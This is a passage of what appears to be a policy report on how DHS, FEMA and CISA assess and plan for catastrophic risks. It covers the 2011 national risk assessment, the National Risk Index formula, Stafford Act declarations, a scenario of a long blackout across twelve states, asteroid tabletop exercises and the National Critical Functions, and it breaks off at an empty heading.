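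Willis and colleagues give a reasonable defense of the higher bar. They point out that cancer already kills about 10 million people a year and civilization has carried on, so a toll spread over decades may do less damage to society than the same number of deaths in one season. But a comparison of six hazards needs the same bar for all of them, and an official could find support in the assessment both for putting climate change on the list and for leaving it off.

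### DHS's own capacity to assess

Congress authorized research centers of this kind in the law that created DHS, partly so that the Secretary could get independent advice, so hiring RAND does not prove that the department lacked capable analysts. The arrangement also offers some continuity when administrations change. Willis, for example, had previously led a study of national homeland security risks.

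The drawback is that the center works in separate tasks, and much of the expertise stays at RAND when a task ends. The Act does not require DHS to update the findings before the next assessment is due in 2033, although the AI chapter needed revision within two years. DHS has commissioned a broad and mostly careful literature survey, but it has not shown that it can produce the combined estimate, keep the analysis current with its own staff, or turn the findings into the strategy that the Act requires.

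## How FEMA measures and ranks risks

FEMA and DHS were ranking risks more than a decade before RAND's assessment. They have used three main tools: a national list of possible disasters, which officials compared in 2011; a process in which states and cities name the threats that would strain them most; and the National Risk Index, which scores counties for natural hazards. These tools help officials decide what to prepare for and where to spend money. A coordinator for catastrophic risk would also need a way to compare familiar disasters, such as floods, with events that have never happened.

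In 2010, the year before the 2011 list, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, judged that DHS analyzed natural disasters well enough to support decisions about preparedness. It did not judge the department's other methods good enough, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable. The committee also advised DHS not to combine terrorism and natural disasters into one measure of risk. Floods and hurricanes happen often enough for analysts to check their estimates against real events, but large terrorist attacks are too rare for that.

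### The national list of 2011

President Obama signed a directive on national preparedness, Presidential Policy Directive 8, on March 30, 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System* (2011) describes it as guidance for everyone from federal agencies to private citizens. The Secretary of Homeland Security, with support from the offices of the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General, led the Strategic National Risk Assessment to identify which incidents the country should prepare for. DHS published a summary, *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), but classified most of the results, including the comparisons between risks.

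Participants from federal agencies and the intelligence community chose 23 kinds of event: nine natural, four accidental and ten deliberate. Each had to have a distinct beginning and end and an explicit link to homeland security missions. Many also had to reach a minimum size:

| Event | What it had to involve |
|---|---|
| Earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire | More than $100 million in direct economic losses |
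| Dam failure | At least one death |
| Accidental food contamination | At least 100 people in hospital and a response in several states |
| Cyberattack on data | At least $1 billion in losses |
| Cyberattack on physical infrastructure | At least one death or $100 million in losses |
| Armed assault or bombing | At least one death or injury |
| Pandemic influenza | About a quarter of the population falling ill |
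| Solar storm, volcanic eruption or nuclear terrorism | No minimum |

DHS left some events without a minimum because an attack that killed few people could still shock the whole country. Most minimums are very low by the standards of catastrophic risk. By one measure in the 2024 assessment, a global catastrophe means $10 trillion in damage, 100,000 times the minimum for a flood.

For each event, analysts estimated how many times a year it would happen and how much harm it would do, giving low, best and high figures for each. They counted six kinds of harm: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, people forced from their homes, psychological distress, and environmental damage. They kept the six separate because they saw no sound way to add them up. They compared events only to within a factor of ten. Where there was too little data, as with severe solar storms, they described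 the risk in words.

Besides drawing on past events, DHS had already used the kind of expert judgment that RAND chose not to collect in 2024. Specialists from several intelligence agencies estimated the frequency of cyberattacks on data, according to a working draft of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015). The draft also shows that analysts took figures for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from a separate DHS assessment of terrorism. But the estimates looked only five years ahead, far short of the 2022 Act's 30-year period.

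Some of the events could be catastrophic. DHS thought a virulent influenza could kill hundreds of thousands of Americans, and the list included a terrorist nuclear bomb in a large city. It did not include nuclear war between states, an asteroid impact or an accident with an engineered pathogen. The volcano on the list was in the Pacific Northwest and affected the surrounding areas and those to the east, a much smaller effect than a supereruption would have. Biological attacks had to target people inside the United States, which excluded an engineered pandemic that began abroad. DHS recommended that planners also consider pandemic diseases other than influenza, a category that later included COVID-19, but it did not assess them.

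Because threats had to have a beginning and an end to be included, DHS excluded slow-building environmental, economic and social trends, though it wrote that future editions should include them. It also admitted that analysts might not have captured the risk from unlikely events with very large consequences where they had relied on historical data.

DHS revised the assessment in 2015 and used it in a new edition of the National Preparedness Goal, the statement of what the country should be ready to do. DHS (2015) called it a continuing assessment and said that separate studies covered persistent risks, long-term trends and how risks affect each other. Analysts also studied power outages reported from 2005 through 2014. Their only scenarios for the failure of the whole national grid were apocalyptic events in which restoring power might be a minor concern. In 2022, Congress told DHS to plan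 for events of nearly that severity.

DHS does not appear to have published another edition since. The National Risk Register that President Trump ordered in 2025 could be used instead to compare risks across the country.

### How states and cities name their own threats

FEMA also collects assessments from states, cities, tribes and territories. In the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA), their planners choose the threats that would challenge their community most, describe what each would do to it, and set targets for the capabilities they would need to respond. In a companion exercise, the Stakeholder Preparedness Review, they estimate what they can already do, identify the gaps and explain how they intend to close them.

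Suppose a city's planners think an earthquake would leave 20,000 people homeless. They might set a target of sheltering all of them within a day. If the city has room for 12,000, it is 8,000 places short, and the planners can use that figure to decide what to buy or to support a grant request. They don't need to know how likely the earthquake is, only that it is plausible and would demand more than the city has.

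This avoids much of the difficulty of estimating rare events, and it lets local people use what they know about their own hospitals and roads. But the choice of threats depends on what planners have in mind. According to FEMA's 2024 National Preparedness Report, the threats they most often named as likely in submissions from 2019 to 2023 were cyberattacks, pandemics, floods, earthquakes and active shooters. From 2020 onward they named pandemics more often than floods or earthquakes. The arrival of COVID-19 probably explains this better than any change in the underlying risk. When FEMA asked planners in 2023 which threats would most strain their capabilities, four of the top five were natural hazards: earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes and floods.

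The method also becomes less useful as the disaster gets larger. A city can aim to shelter 20,000 people because it can expect supplies and staff from elsewhere. Its planners can hardly set a useful target for a catastrophe in which their own government has stopped working and every other city needs the same help. No single city has a reason to plan to prevent a nuclear war or deflect an asteroid, either. Adding up local gaps can therefore show the country's shortage of shelter beds while missing national problems that no locality regards as its own.

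FEMA uses the submissions in the National Preparedness Report, which the 2011 directive has required it to produce every year. The report combines them with federal data and a household survey. In 2023, 51 percent of adults surveyed believed they were prepared for a disaster, up from 42 percent in 2017. The report's stated purpose is to support decisions about priorities and resources. The 2024 edition concentrated on four capabilities that communities found difficult: mass care, public warnings, infrastructure and cybersecurity. It left out the views of the companies that own and operate critical infrastructure, which FEMA considered beyond the report's scope.

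FEMA did warn in the same edition that attackers could use AI to feed false data to the sensors that run industrial systems, and that AI could make it much easier for people without expertise to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These warnings are reasonable, but the summary of findings gives no likelihood or scale for either threat, so an official could not use them to compare the risks of AI with those of hurricanes.

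### The formula behind the National Risk Index

FEMA's National Risk Index rates 18 natural hazards, from avalanches to winter weather, on a common scale. FEMA began work on it in 2016 and released it in stages in 2020 and 2021. The agency chose hazards that appeared in at least half of the states' disaster plans, then added some, such as tsunamis and volcanoes, that threaten fewer states but could do catastrophic damage there. It left out dam and levee failures, and dropped sinking ground because no reliable national data existed.

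The central quantity is expected annual loss, the average damage a hazard causes in a place each year:

**Expected annual loss = exposure × annual frequency × historic loss ratio**

Exposure is the value of the buildings and people the hazard could damage, plus crops and livestock for some hazards. Annual frequency is the average number of events per year. The historic loss ratio is the share of the exposed value that an event typically destroys. To put people and buildings on the same scale, FEMA counts each death, or every ten injuries, as a loss of $11.6 million, according to its *Expected Annual Loss*.

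FEMA then adjusts for the people who live there:

**Risk = expected annual loss × community risk factor**

The community risk factor rises with social vulnerability, which includes poverty and disability, and falls with community resilience, the ability to prepare for a disaster and recover from it. The factor ranges from 0.5 to 2, with most places near 1, so if two communities have the same expected loss, one's risk value can be at most four times the other's.

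FEMA's *National Risk Index Technical Documentation* (2023) works through the first formula for hail in one county, which has 3.9 hailstorms in an average year:

| | Buildings | People | Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | $28.21 billion | 310,235 people, or $3.6 trillion | $77.03 million |
| Storms per year | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Historic loss ratio | 0.000031 | 0.000000013 | 0.0000032 |
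| Expected annual loss | $3.47 million | $185,600 | $968 |

The inputs are rounded, so multiplying them gives slightly different results. The three losses add up to about $3.66 million a year. A community risk factor of 1.2 would bring the county's risk value for hail to about $4.4 million. FEMA adds the values for all 18 hazards and ranks the county against every other county on a scale from 0 to 100.

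Those scores are relative. If every county became twice as dangerous, all the dollar values would double but no county's score would change. The scores are fine for deciding which counties need help first, but they are a poor guide to whether the nation is getting safer.

### A hazard with no history

The formula depends on a record of past events, so an unprecedented hazard causes problems at two of its three steps. FEMA never meant the index to cover pandemics, but if someone applied the formula to an engineered pandemic in the hail county, the exposure would be easy to calculate, at 310,235 people, or $3.6 trillion. The frequency would be zero, because no such pandemic has occurred. The historic loss ratio would be undefined, because it is the average of losses from past events, and averaging no events means dividing zero by zero.

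If a hazard's frequency in a county is zero, FEMA sets the expected annual loss to zero and gives the county no risk rating for that hazard. If the data are missing, FEMA marks the county as having insufficient data and leaves the hazard out of the county's total. An official who looks only at the total can't tell whether a hazard is absent or lacks data.

If a county has never had a tornado, FEMA estimates its loss ratio using data from places that have. FEMA's *Historic Loss Ratio* explains that analysts blend averages from the county, the surrounding area, the region and the nation, and give more weight to averages that are based on more events and vary less. This works well for tornadoes, but not for a hazard that has never struck the country, because there is no data.

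The analysts sometimes set a minimum frequency. In the 2023 edition, an area that tsunamis could reach but that had no recorded tsunami was assigned a frequency of once in about 222 years, roughly the length of the record. This is better than assuming zero, but the figure depends more on when record-keeping began than on how often tsunamis occur.

Someone could instead guess the pandemic's annual probability. Suppose it would kill 1 percent of the county's population. At a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected annual loss is about $36 million, ten times the loss from hail. At 1 in a million, it is about $36,000, a hundredth of the loss from hail. The formula produces a figure in both cases, but the guess determines whether the pandemic ranks above or below hail.

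Even a very long record of volcanic eruptions can miss the worst case. The 2023 edition used eruptions from about the last 11,300 years, a shorter period than the roughly 15,000 years between supereruptions given in the 2024 assessment. FEMA treated the area within 100 kilometers of each active volcano as the worst-case area of impact, and it counted only buildings and people. A supereruption would do most of its harm by ruining harvests far outside that area. FEMA expanded its volcano data in December 2025, but more data alone would not account for a global food shortage.

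### A rare disaster and a routine flood

Suppose that analysts do know how often a rare disaster happens and what it would cost. An average can still make it look the same as an ordinary nuisance. Here are two invented hazards in one large county:

| | Routine flood | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average frequency | Once a year | Once in 10,000 years |
| Loss each time | $10 million | $100 billion |
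| Expected annual loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of at least one in 30 years | Nearly certain | About 0.3 percent |

The index would give these two hazards the same expected annual loss, but a loss 10,000 times as large can be much more than 10,000 times as bad. The county could pay for the flood out of its yearly budget and repair the damage with local builders. The rare disaster could destroy the tax base, the building firms and the hospitals together, so people would go on suffering long after the period covered by a simple count of the damage.

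The flood estimate is also easier to correct, because analysts could check it against ten years of repair bills. If the rare disaster actually happened once in 1,000 years, its expected loss would be $100 million a year instead of $10 million, but centuries might pass before anyone noticed the error.

County averages don't show whether losses happen at the same time. A disaster that strikes 1,000 counties on the same day can produce the same expected loss in each of them as 1,000 separate local disasters spread over many years. But when all 1,000 are struck at once, none of them is left undamaged to help the others. FEMA warns users that the index does not account for economic and physical connections between regions. It also acknowledges that its usual method makes rare, high-consequence events hard to estimate. Of four rare hazards it discusses (earthquakes, hurricanes, tsunamis and volcanoes),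 it considered only the earthquake data good enough for an accurate figure.

Expected loss can still rank catastrophes highly. About 340 million people live in the United States. At FEMA's value of $11.6 million per life, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing all of them is an expected loss of about $394 billion a year. That is over four times the $92.9 billion in damage that the country's 28 largest weather and climate disasters caused in 2023. If FEMA included extinction risks at anything like that probability, they would outrank most of the hazards it now ranks. Averaging is a problem for local recovery, but for the largest risks the more serious problem is that nobody has included them in the calculation.

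### The index since 2025

In December 2024, FEMA launched a prototype Future Risk Index, which projected each county's future losses from coastal flooding, extreme heat, wildfire, hurricanes and drought under different levels of greenhouse gas emissions. The original is no longer available from FEMA, but the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* links to a recreated version.

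In December 2025, FEMA moved the National Risk Index from a separate website into another mapping program, the Resilience Analysis and Planning Tool, and updated the hazard data. The move was meant to give planners a single place to look, according to FEMA's *NRI Data Shutdown Notice*. In May 2026, officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had no plan for another update.

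GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026), published in September, found that FEMA had consulted about 80 technical experts when it designed the index, documented its sources and limits, and checked its data carefully. But FEMA had not shown local planners how to use the results to make decisions, and it had no regular way to hear from them. After a public consultation in 2023, FEMA listed 152 items to address, and by April 2025 it had completed 14. Some emergency managers told the auditors that the index added little to their planning, and some state officials thought it misrepresented thinly populated areas. The auditors interviewed too few people to establish how common these doubts are.

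GAO's most serious criticism concerns FEMA's decision in 2025 to replace its measure of social vulnerability with one from the Census Bureau, partly to fit the administration's priorities. Three years earlier, a working group that FEMA had convened judged the Census measure unsuitable and worried that errors in it could make vulnerable communities look safe. FEMA compared the old and new measures and found that more than half of counties received a different value for social vulnerability. But it did not run a sensitivity analysis, which would have shown how much the new values changed the counties' overall risk scores.

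GAO recommended that FEMA run such tests whenever it makes a significant change. DHS refused, saying that it had already done one and would not need more because it planned no further updates. GAO rejected both points. DHS accepted the other two recommendations, on guidance and feedback, and promised to act on them by the end of 2027. It also said that FEMA would follow a 2022 law requiring a review of these products at least every five years.

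The refusal matters more for catastrophic risk than for hail. Hail estimates rest on thousands of storms, so a questionable assumption may not change them much. An estimate for an event without precedent consists mostly of assumptions, and sensitivity analysis is one of the few ways to find out which ones most affect the result.

### What FEMA built these tools for

Much of this criticism faults FEMA for not doing something it never set out to do. Officials used the 2011 assessment to decide which capabilities the country needed, such as mass care. Communities use THIRA to find gaps and manage grants. FEMA designed the National Risk Index for broad comparisons between places, and tells users in the documentation not to treat the results as an absolute measure of risk. Maryland's emergency managers have used the index to find communities with both a high risk of coastal flooding and poor access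 to transport, which is a sensible way to choose where to spend a limited budget.

Leaving global catastrophes out of a county ranking also makes sense. A severe engineered pandemic would threaten nearly every county, so adding it might raise all their dollar values without much changing their order. That would give FEMA little help in choosing between a levee in Louisiana and a storm shelter in Oklahoma. What a county buys for floods can also help in a worse disaster.

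This defense is convincing for grants to states and cities, though GAO's interviews suggest that the index could do even that job better. A national coordinator would have to make a different choice, such as whether to spend the next billion dollars on levees or on detecting new pathogens, and neither THIRA nor the index is adequate for that. The 2011 assessment came closest, because it compared natural disasters, accidents and attacks and used expert judgment where historical data were lacking. DHS could revive that method with a longer time horizon, larger events and published ranges. It would need analysts to keep the work up to date, and DHS's reply to GAO, which relied on the absence of planned updates, is not encouraging.

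## How FEMA plans for catastrophes and what sets the plans in motion

A disaster plan has to specify who will deliver supplies such as water, under what authority and with whose money. FEMA has worked out these details much more thoroughly than its rankings of risk. But most of the money and authority depend on a presidential declaration, and the plans work best when much of the country is unharmed.

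### From a national goal to an annex

FEMA calls the National Preparedness Goal, a single sentence, the cornerstone of its preparedness system. It takes its five mission areas from the sentence's five verbs, which run from "prevent" to "recover." Frameworks describe how governments, companies and charities share the work in each area. The best known is the National Response Framework. Its fourth edition (FEMA, 2019) includes lessons from the hurricanes and wildfires of 2017.

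The Federal Interagency Operational Plans turn the frameworks into instructions for federal agencies. FEMA once had a separate plan for each mission area, but its *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) combined two of them. It applies to every kind of disaster and leaves the details of particular threats to five incident annexes: food and agriculture, biological incidents, power outages, nuclear and radiological incidents, and oil and chemical incidents. The annex required by the 2022 Act would cover catastrophe in general, which none of these five does.

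Agencies can use several annexes together. For example, if a terrorist nuclear bomb blacked out a region, they could use the nuclear and power outage annexes while the FBI led the criminal investigation. Under the 2023 plan, federal agencies would change how they work in a pandemic, for instance by having staff work online.

The power outage annex comes closest to the conditions that Congress described in 2022. FEMA finished an earlier edition in June 2017, and the current one is the *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025). It applies to outages from any cause, including storms, cyberattacks, asteroids and severe space weather. FEMA coordinates the work of keeping people alive during an outage. The annex is not a plan for repairing the grid, which utilities do, with the Department of Energy coordinating any federal help.

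### A blackout in twelve states

Suppose a solar storm in January destroys large transformers and cuts power to twelve eastern states. Utilities expect to restore some areas within ten days, but others will take three months.

The utilities start work without waiting for the federal government. They usually repair power plants and major transmission lines first, then substations, then the supply to critical facilities, and homes last. They borrow crews from other companies under mutual-aid agreements. Governors can call out the National Guard and ask other states for help through an interstate compact.

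FEMA expects about 15 percent of backup generators to fail after 24 hours of continuous use, and diesel stored for over a year can damage the rest. Dialysis centers generally have no generators, so they would have to send patients to centers with power.

When a state can't cope, its governor asks the president for a declaration under the Stafford Act, normally with evidence of the damage. A major disaster declaration makes the widest range of aid available, but it covers only natural catastrophes and fires, floods and explosions of any cause. An emergency declaration can cover any occasion when the president decides federal help is needed. It offers less aid, initially limited to $5 million, though the president can exceed that limit by reporting to Congress.

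A solar storm is a natural event, so the twelve governors could request major disaster declarations. If hackers had caused the same blackout without starting a fire or an explosion, the president would probably have to declare an emergency instead, even though the people without power would need the same things.

The president can also declare an emergency without a governor's request if the federal government has the main responsibility for responding, as President Clinton did after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. This power would be useful if state governments were largely inoperable, a situation Congress told DHS to plan for.

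A declaration lets FEMA draw on the Disaster Relief Fund, its main account for disaster aid. Congress does not always put enough money into the fund. In 2023 and 2024, FEMA ran so short that it had to restrict spending for months.

FEMA can use the fund to issue mission assignments, which are work orders to other federal agencies. Under FEMA's rules, each assignment must be for a specific task that the receiving agency isn't already responsible for under its own authority. One kind of assignment helps a state. For example, FEMA could order the Army Corps of Engineers to install generators at a state's water plants, and the state would normally pay a quarter of the cost. The other kind brings in another department's staff to support FEMA's own operations. The federal government pays the full cost of this support, which can start before the president has declared an emergency or major disaster.

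Direct help to states normally ends 60 days after the declaration, so FEMA officials would have to extend it in the areas waiting three months for power. No mission assignment can last longer than two years.

Without a Stafford Act declaration, FEMA can still coordinate a response, but it can't use the Disaster Relief Fund or issue mission assignments. The lead agency generally has to pay other agencies for their help out of its own budget. FEMA's planners warn that an agency with legal authority but no quick access to people and supplies would be "severely limited" in what it could do.

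Even with a declaration, FEMA mostly pays other departments for help rather than commanding them. The Secretary of Energy settles disputes over which parts of the grid to restore first, and the Secretary of Defense keeps command of the troops.

The federal government does not normally support investor-owned utilities under the Stafford Act, although they serve more than two-thirds of the population. FEMA allows rare, very brief exceptions when a state or local government asks for help with a lifesaving task. Utilities owned by cities or by their customers are eligible for aid. FEMA could therefore pay for a generator at a hospital but would not normally pay an investor-owned utility to replace the transformer that supplies the hospital.

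### Where the help comes from

FEMA's planners assume that federal help would be scarce. They would send most of it first to areas where power should return within two weeks, rather than to the places facing the longest outages. Keeping water and hospitals running in the areas with short outages would limit the damage and prepare them to take in people from places with longer ones. Areas with the next shortest outages would follow. In the worst-hit places, FEMA would concentrate on dense neighborhoods and people who can't leave.

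The expected length of the outage therefore matters more than any other fact. An outage of less than seven days does not call for the special measures in the annex. Between seven and 14 days, the decision depends on location, because supplies run down faster in cities than in rural areas. For outages longer than 30 days, FEMA would use every measure, including relocating people. The annex gives no rule for outages of 14 to 30 days.

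This is a sensible way to divide scarce supplies in the twelve-state blackout, but it depends on having somewhere to send people. In a national blackout lasting months, no area would expect power within two weeks. FEMA's planners warn that power outside the affected area could be limited, that utilities' mutual aid could be overstretched, and that the federal government has few generators of its own. But they don't describe an alternative for when no region has power.

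The past outages listed in the annex could not have tested this. The 2003 blackout left more than 50 million people without power, but for no more than four days in the United States. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, utilities restored power to 99 percent of customers within two weeks. Hurricane Maria left 3.7 million people in Puerto Rico without electricity in 2017, but the mainland still had power, as well as planes and food to send, and FEMA carried out its longest sustained airlift of food and water.

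Spare parts are another weakness. Utilities have several arrangements for sharing transformers, but the United States also imports large transformers. If the solar storm had damaged grids in other countries too, their utilities would try to buy the same equipment.

In its 2023 response plan, FEMA is more pessimistic about state aid than about military aid. It assumes that states and localities will have exhausted their mutual aid, but that coordination with the armed forces will be necessary. But Congress told planners to allow for the possibility that the military might be too busy to help much.

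### Rehearsing long blackouts and asteroid impacts

FEMA has rehearsed long power outages, though not necessarily very long ones. It held a six-hour workshop in Boston at which participants reviewed how their organizations would keep working through a prolonged outage (FEMA, 2018). Secure the Grid, an advocacy group for better protection of the electricity supply, complained in *Long-Term Power Outage* that the scenario covered only a little over two weeks, and that the last part of another planned exercise was set seven days after a winter storm. The complaint is reasonable, since FEMA itself treats 30 days as the point at which people may have to relocate.

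The asteroid exercises were more ambitious. NASA and FEMA have held five since 2013. The second, in 2014, took place at FEMA's headquarters and introduced officials to the problem, according to NASA's *Summary Report on TTX#2* (2014). The two most recent used scenarios with very different warning times.

NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 4 After Action Report* (2022) describes a February 2022 exercise in which more than 200 people planned for a possible asteroid impact with six months' warning. The organizers released information in stages. At first, the imaginary asteroid had a 71 percent chance of hitting Earth and could be anywhere from 40 to 440 meters wide. Two months before impact, participants learned that it would certainly hit North Carolina, but the radius of the damage could still be anything up to 100 miles. They learned only six days before impact that the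 asteroid was 70 meters wide and would probably explode near Winston-Salem, endangering hundreds of thousands of people. Local officials therefore had to consider evacuation long before they knew how large an area to evacuate.

In the exercise, NASA's experts told participants that there was no practical way to deflect the asteroid in time, and that the country could not launch a spacecraft soon enough even to inspect it. The exercise exposed 11 gaps, but NASA judged the National Response Framework flexible enough for an asteroid impact. That judgment supports the all-hazards approach, at least for a regional disaster that other states could help with.

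One of the gaps was that some agencies with a role in asteroid defense knew little about the common system that emergency responders use to organize themselves. Two years later, NASA had trained more people to model impact damage and was preparing a new telescope for launch in late 2027. NASA addressed the agencies' unfamiliarity with the emergency system in its progress report only by suggesting that scientists review how the system works.

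About 95 people took part in the April 2024 exercise, which assumed 14 years' warning. According to NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024), the asteroid's size was again very uncertain, and astronomers would not be able to observe it for seven months. Many participants wanted more information as soon as possible but doubted that anyone would pay for it until the danger was clearer. They also thought it would be hard to keep preparations going for 14 years through budget cycles, changes of leadership and public fatigue. The report proposed periodic briefings and more exercises to address this.

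That seems weak for such a serious problem. FEMA's usual tools would not solve it either, because mission assignments expire within two years. FEMA could find 14 years' warning harder to use than six months', because the work would depend on ordinary budgets instead of disaster money.

SpacePolicyOnline's *Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024) quotes NASA's Lindley Johnson as saying that the biggest gap was the failure to find all the asteroids. FEMA can do little to help find them, but it can help other agencies think through what happens if a search or a deflection fails.

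### What FEMA does well

FEMA already has much of what a national body would need after a catastrophe. Each of its ten regions has a center that can coordinate help before a field office opens. Its incident management teams go to the scene and work alongside state officials. In May, FEMA (2026) reported that more than 270 members of these teams had trained in the previous several months. FEMA also runs a clearinghouse through which more than 500 large companies share information in a disaster.

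FEMA's ties to states matter because most responses begin there. South Carolina, for instance, has its own plan for long power outages. The state's planners, like FEMA's, expect some backup generators to fail, according to the South Carolina Emergency Management Division's *SC LTPO Plan* (2025). NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026) notes that the council President Trump appointed to review FEMA has recommended standards for catastrophic planning and exercises. These standards could help states with weaker plans.

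FEMA also works on continuity, which means keeping essential functions going when an organization has lost its building, its power or many of its staff. The whole response plan depends on this because, according to FEMA, federal agencies can provide help only if they can keep performing their own essential functions. FEMA also wants the most important national functions to continue with almost no interruption. But backup sites need electricity too, and according to the power outage annex, their supply may be limited.

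FEMA's administrator can send national alerts, but most people now receive warnings on their phones, which might work less well than car radios in a long blackout.

FEMA has a disaster fund, regional offices and the power to pay other departments for help. No other civilian agency described in these plans has all three, which is a strong reason to give FEMA a large role in planning for the consequences of catastrophes.

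### Before the damage, and beyond the border

FEMA can do much less before a catastrophe than after one. The president can declare an emergency before any damage occurs, to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe." This works well for a hurricane two days from land. It would be harder to use for a laboratory that might someday release a pathogen, and sending generators or food would not make the laboratory safer.

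FEMA's work under these plans is also domestic. If a blackout or an epidemic requires help from abroad, the State Department deals with the other governments. FEMA could help American hospitals prepare for a disease spreading in another country, but it has no role under these plans in stopping the outbreak there.

Most of FEMA's preventive work consists of mitigation grants, which pay to reduce the damage from future disasters. One program provides money after a disaster declaration, while another, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), funds projects in advance. FEMA canceled BRIC in April 2025 and reinstated it in March 2026 after several states sued, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly*. The program now favors construction projects that are ready to start, which may get money out faster but makes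 it less useful for work such as strengthening public health services.

Mitigation grants can be very effective against floods. For the twelve-state blackout, they could pay for backup power at a water plant. They can't do much about nuclear arsenals or engineered pathogens, where prevention means changing what governments, companies or scientists do.

### Disasters without a clear beginning

Extreme heat shows how hard it is to get a Stafford Act declaration for a slow-building threat, even a natural and domestic one. The law's definition of a major disaster includes drought but does not mention heat. In 2024, heat killed more than twice as many Americans as any other weather hazard the National Weather Service tracks, yet no president has granted a disaster declaration for it.

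Governors have seldom asked for federal help with extreme heat. The federal government turned down Missouri in 1980 and Illinois after the 1995 Chicago heat wave because it did not consider either event severe enough. When California asked in 2022 for help with extreme heat and wildfires, FEMA replied that it assessed distinct events, not seasonal conditions. Such requests are also hard to support with the usual evidence. Inspectors can count flooded houses within days, but doctors may need months to establish how many people died because of heat.

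Congress could amend the law to name extreme heat, allow longer deadlines, and count illness and lost work as well as broken buildings. Some members have proposed adding heat to the definition. Deanne Criswell, then FEMA's administrator, told a House hearing in 2023 that this wasn't necessary because the definition was already broad enough. She may have been right about the law, but past refusals suggest that governors can't rely on it.

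An amendment would make requests easier to argue for, but the president could still refuse them. It would also increase demand on a fund that already runs short. It would help more with heat waves, which are temporary, than with rising seas. Disaster relief is a poor way to fund adaptation to rising seas because a coastal town needs money to raise its roads or move its houses years before the water arrives.

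States can plan for such changes without a declaration, and FEMA could require them to through its guidance. Under President Biden, FEMA required states to consider climate change in their mitigation plans. It removed that requirement from its guide for states in 2025, according to *Mitigation Planning Guide*, a notice from the National Association of County and City Health Officials.

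## CISA's risk center and the National Critical Functions

The National Risk Management Center (NRMC), a unit of CISA, studies how a power failure would cut off a city's water and what would fail next, while FEMA's planners work out who will bring water to the city. A catastrophe could do much of its harm through such chains of failures, which FEMA's county rankings leave out.

### Where the center came from

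DHS has employed infrastructure analysts since it opened. After several reorganizations, they worked in the Office of Cyber and Infrastructure Analysis. In July 2018, Secretary of Homeland Security Kirstjen Nielsen announced that the National Risk Management Center (NRMC) would replace that office. The center was meant to bring companies and agencies together to work on risks that cross sectors, especially cyberattacks.

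Congress created CISA that November. The law required the agency to assess risks to infrastructure and to have three divisions: cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications. NRMC is not one of these, and CISA set it up as an additional division, according to the Congressional Research Service. A future director could therefore probably merge or close the center without asking Congress, as long as someone at CISA still did the assessments. This gives long-term work little protection. In 2025 the administration asked Congress to cut the center's funding by nearly three-quarters.

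The center's modeling has an older legal basis in the 2001 law that defined critical infrastructure. That law also established the National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, which later became part of NRMC's work. Researchers at Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories built its computer models, which represent systems such as power lines and pipelines as networks. Analysts remove part of a network, then calculate where the load would go and which other services would lose their supply.

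Unlike FEMA's loss formula, simulation lets analysts study events that have never happened. But the results depend on knowing what is connected to what, and private companies hold much of that information. Many governments also lack the skills for this work. Some states told federal auditors that they didn't have the expertise to model complex infrastructure well enough to predict the effects of a failure, which is a good argument for having one national center do the modeling.

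### From lists of assets to functions

NRMC's main idea is that the government should focus on keeping services running, whichever buildings and machines provide them. Experience with the classified list of vital assets had shown the need for this approach. An asset reaches the top level of that list only if its loss would pass set thresholds for at least two of four kinds of harm: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation, and damage to national security. DHS compares harm at this level to that of Hurricane Katrina or the September 11 attacks. In May 2021, 88 assets were at this level.

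GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) describes how such a list can mislead. Before a major hurricane in 2017, water sector officials found that the list included high-risk assets such as a major hospital but left out the water systems those assets depended on. Even a hospital with a well-protected building would have to evacuate if its water failed.

The list also missed failures with a common cause. The loss of one large transformer might not meet the thresholds, and the grid might cope without it. But if many transformers had the same flaw, an attacker could disable them together and black out a region. CISA also turned down some nominations because states hadn't shown that the deaths would be "prompt," although many of the deaths in a long blackout would be gradual.

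Nine of the 12 CISA officials GAO interviewed doubted that the list was relevant or useful, as did all 10 infrastructure stakeholders asked about it. From 2017 on, no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories sent updates in any fiscal year. CISA kept the list anyway because the law requires it and FEMA uses it to calculate some grants.

Allied planners in World War II faced the same problem as DHS, but from the attacker's side. They looked for the few factories whose destruction would cripple the Axis economies. The Congressional Research Service notes that they had persistent trouble finding these factories, and that the enemy's economy often adapted after a successful raid.

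In April 2019 CISA (2019) released the first set of National Critical Functions. The definition resembles the legal one for critical infrastructure, but it covers the "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" of a service as well as the loss of an asset. An election system that keeps running but that voters no longer trust would therefore count. CISA sorted the 55 functions into four groups:

| Group | Functions | Examples |
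|---|---|---|
| Connect | 9 | Operate core communications networks; provide satellite navigation and timing |
| Distribute | 9 | Distribute electricity; transport materials by pipeline |
| Manage | 24 | Provide medical care; conduct elections; manage wastewater |
| Supply | 13 | Supply water; produce and provide agricultural products |

Many of the National Critical Functions cut across the 16 sectors. Providing medical care, for example, involves the health sector and ten others, including chemicals, transportation and water. Every sector protects sensitive information, and 14 of them manage hazardous materials. Organizing by function reflects how the economy works more realistically than organizing by sector, but it is harder to administer. Although the Environmental Protection Agency is an obvious lead for supplying water, no department is an obvious lead for maintaining supply chains.

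### How the method works

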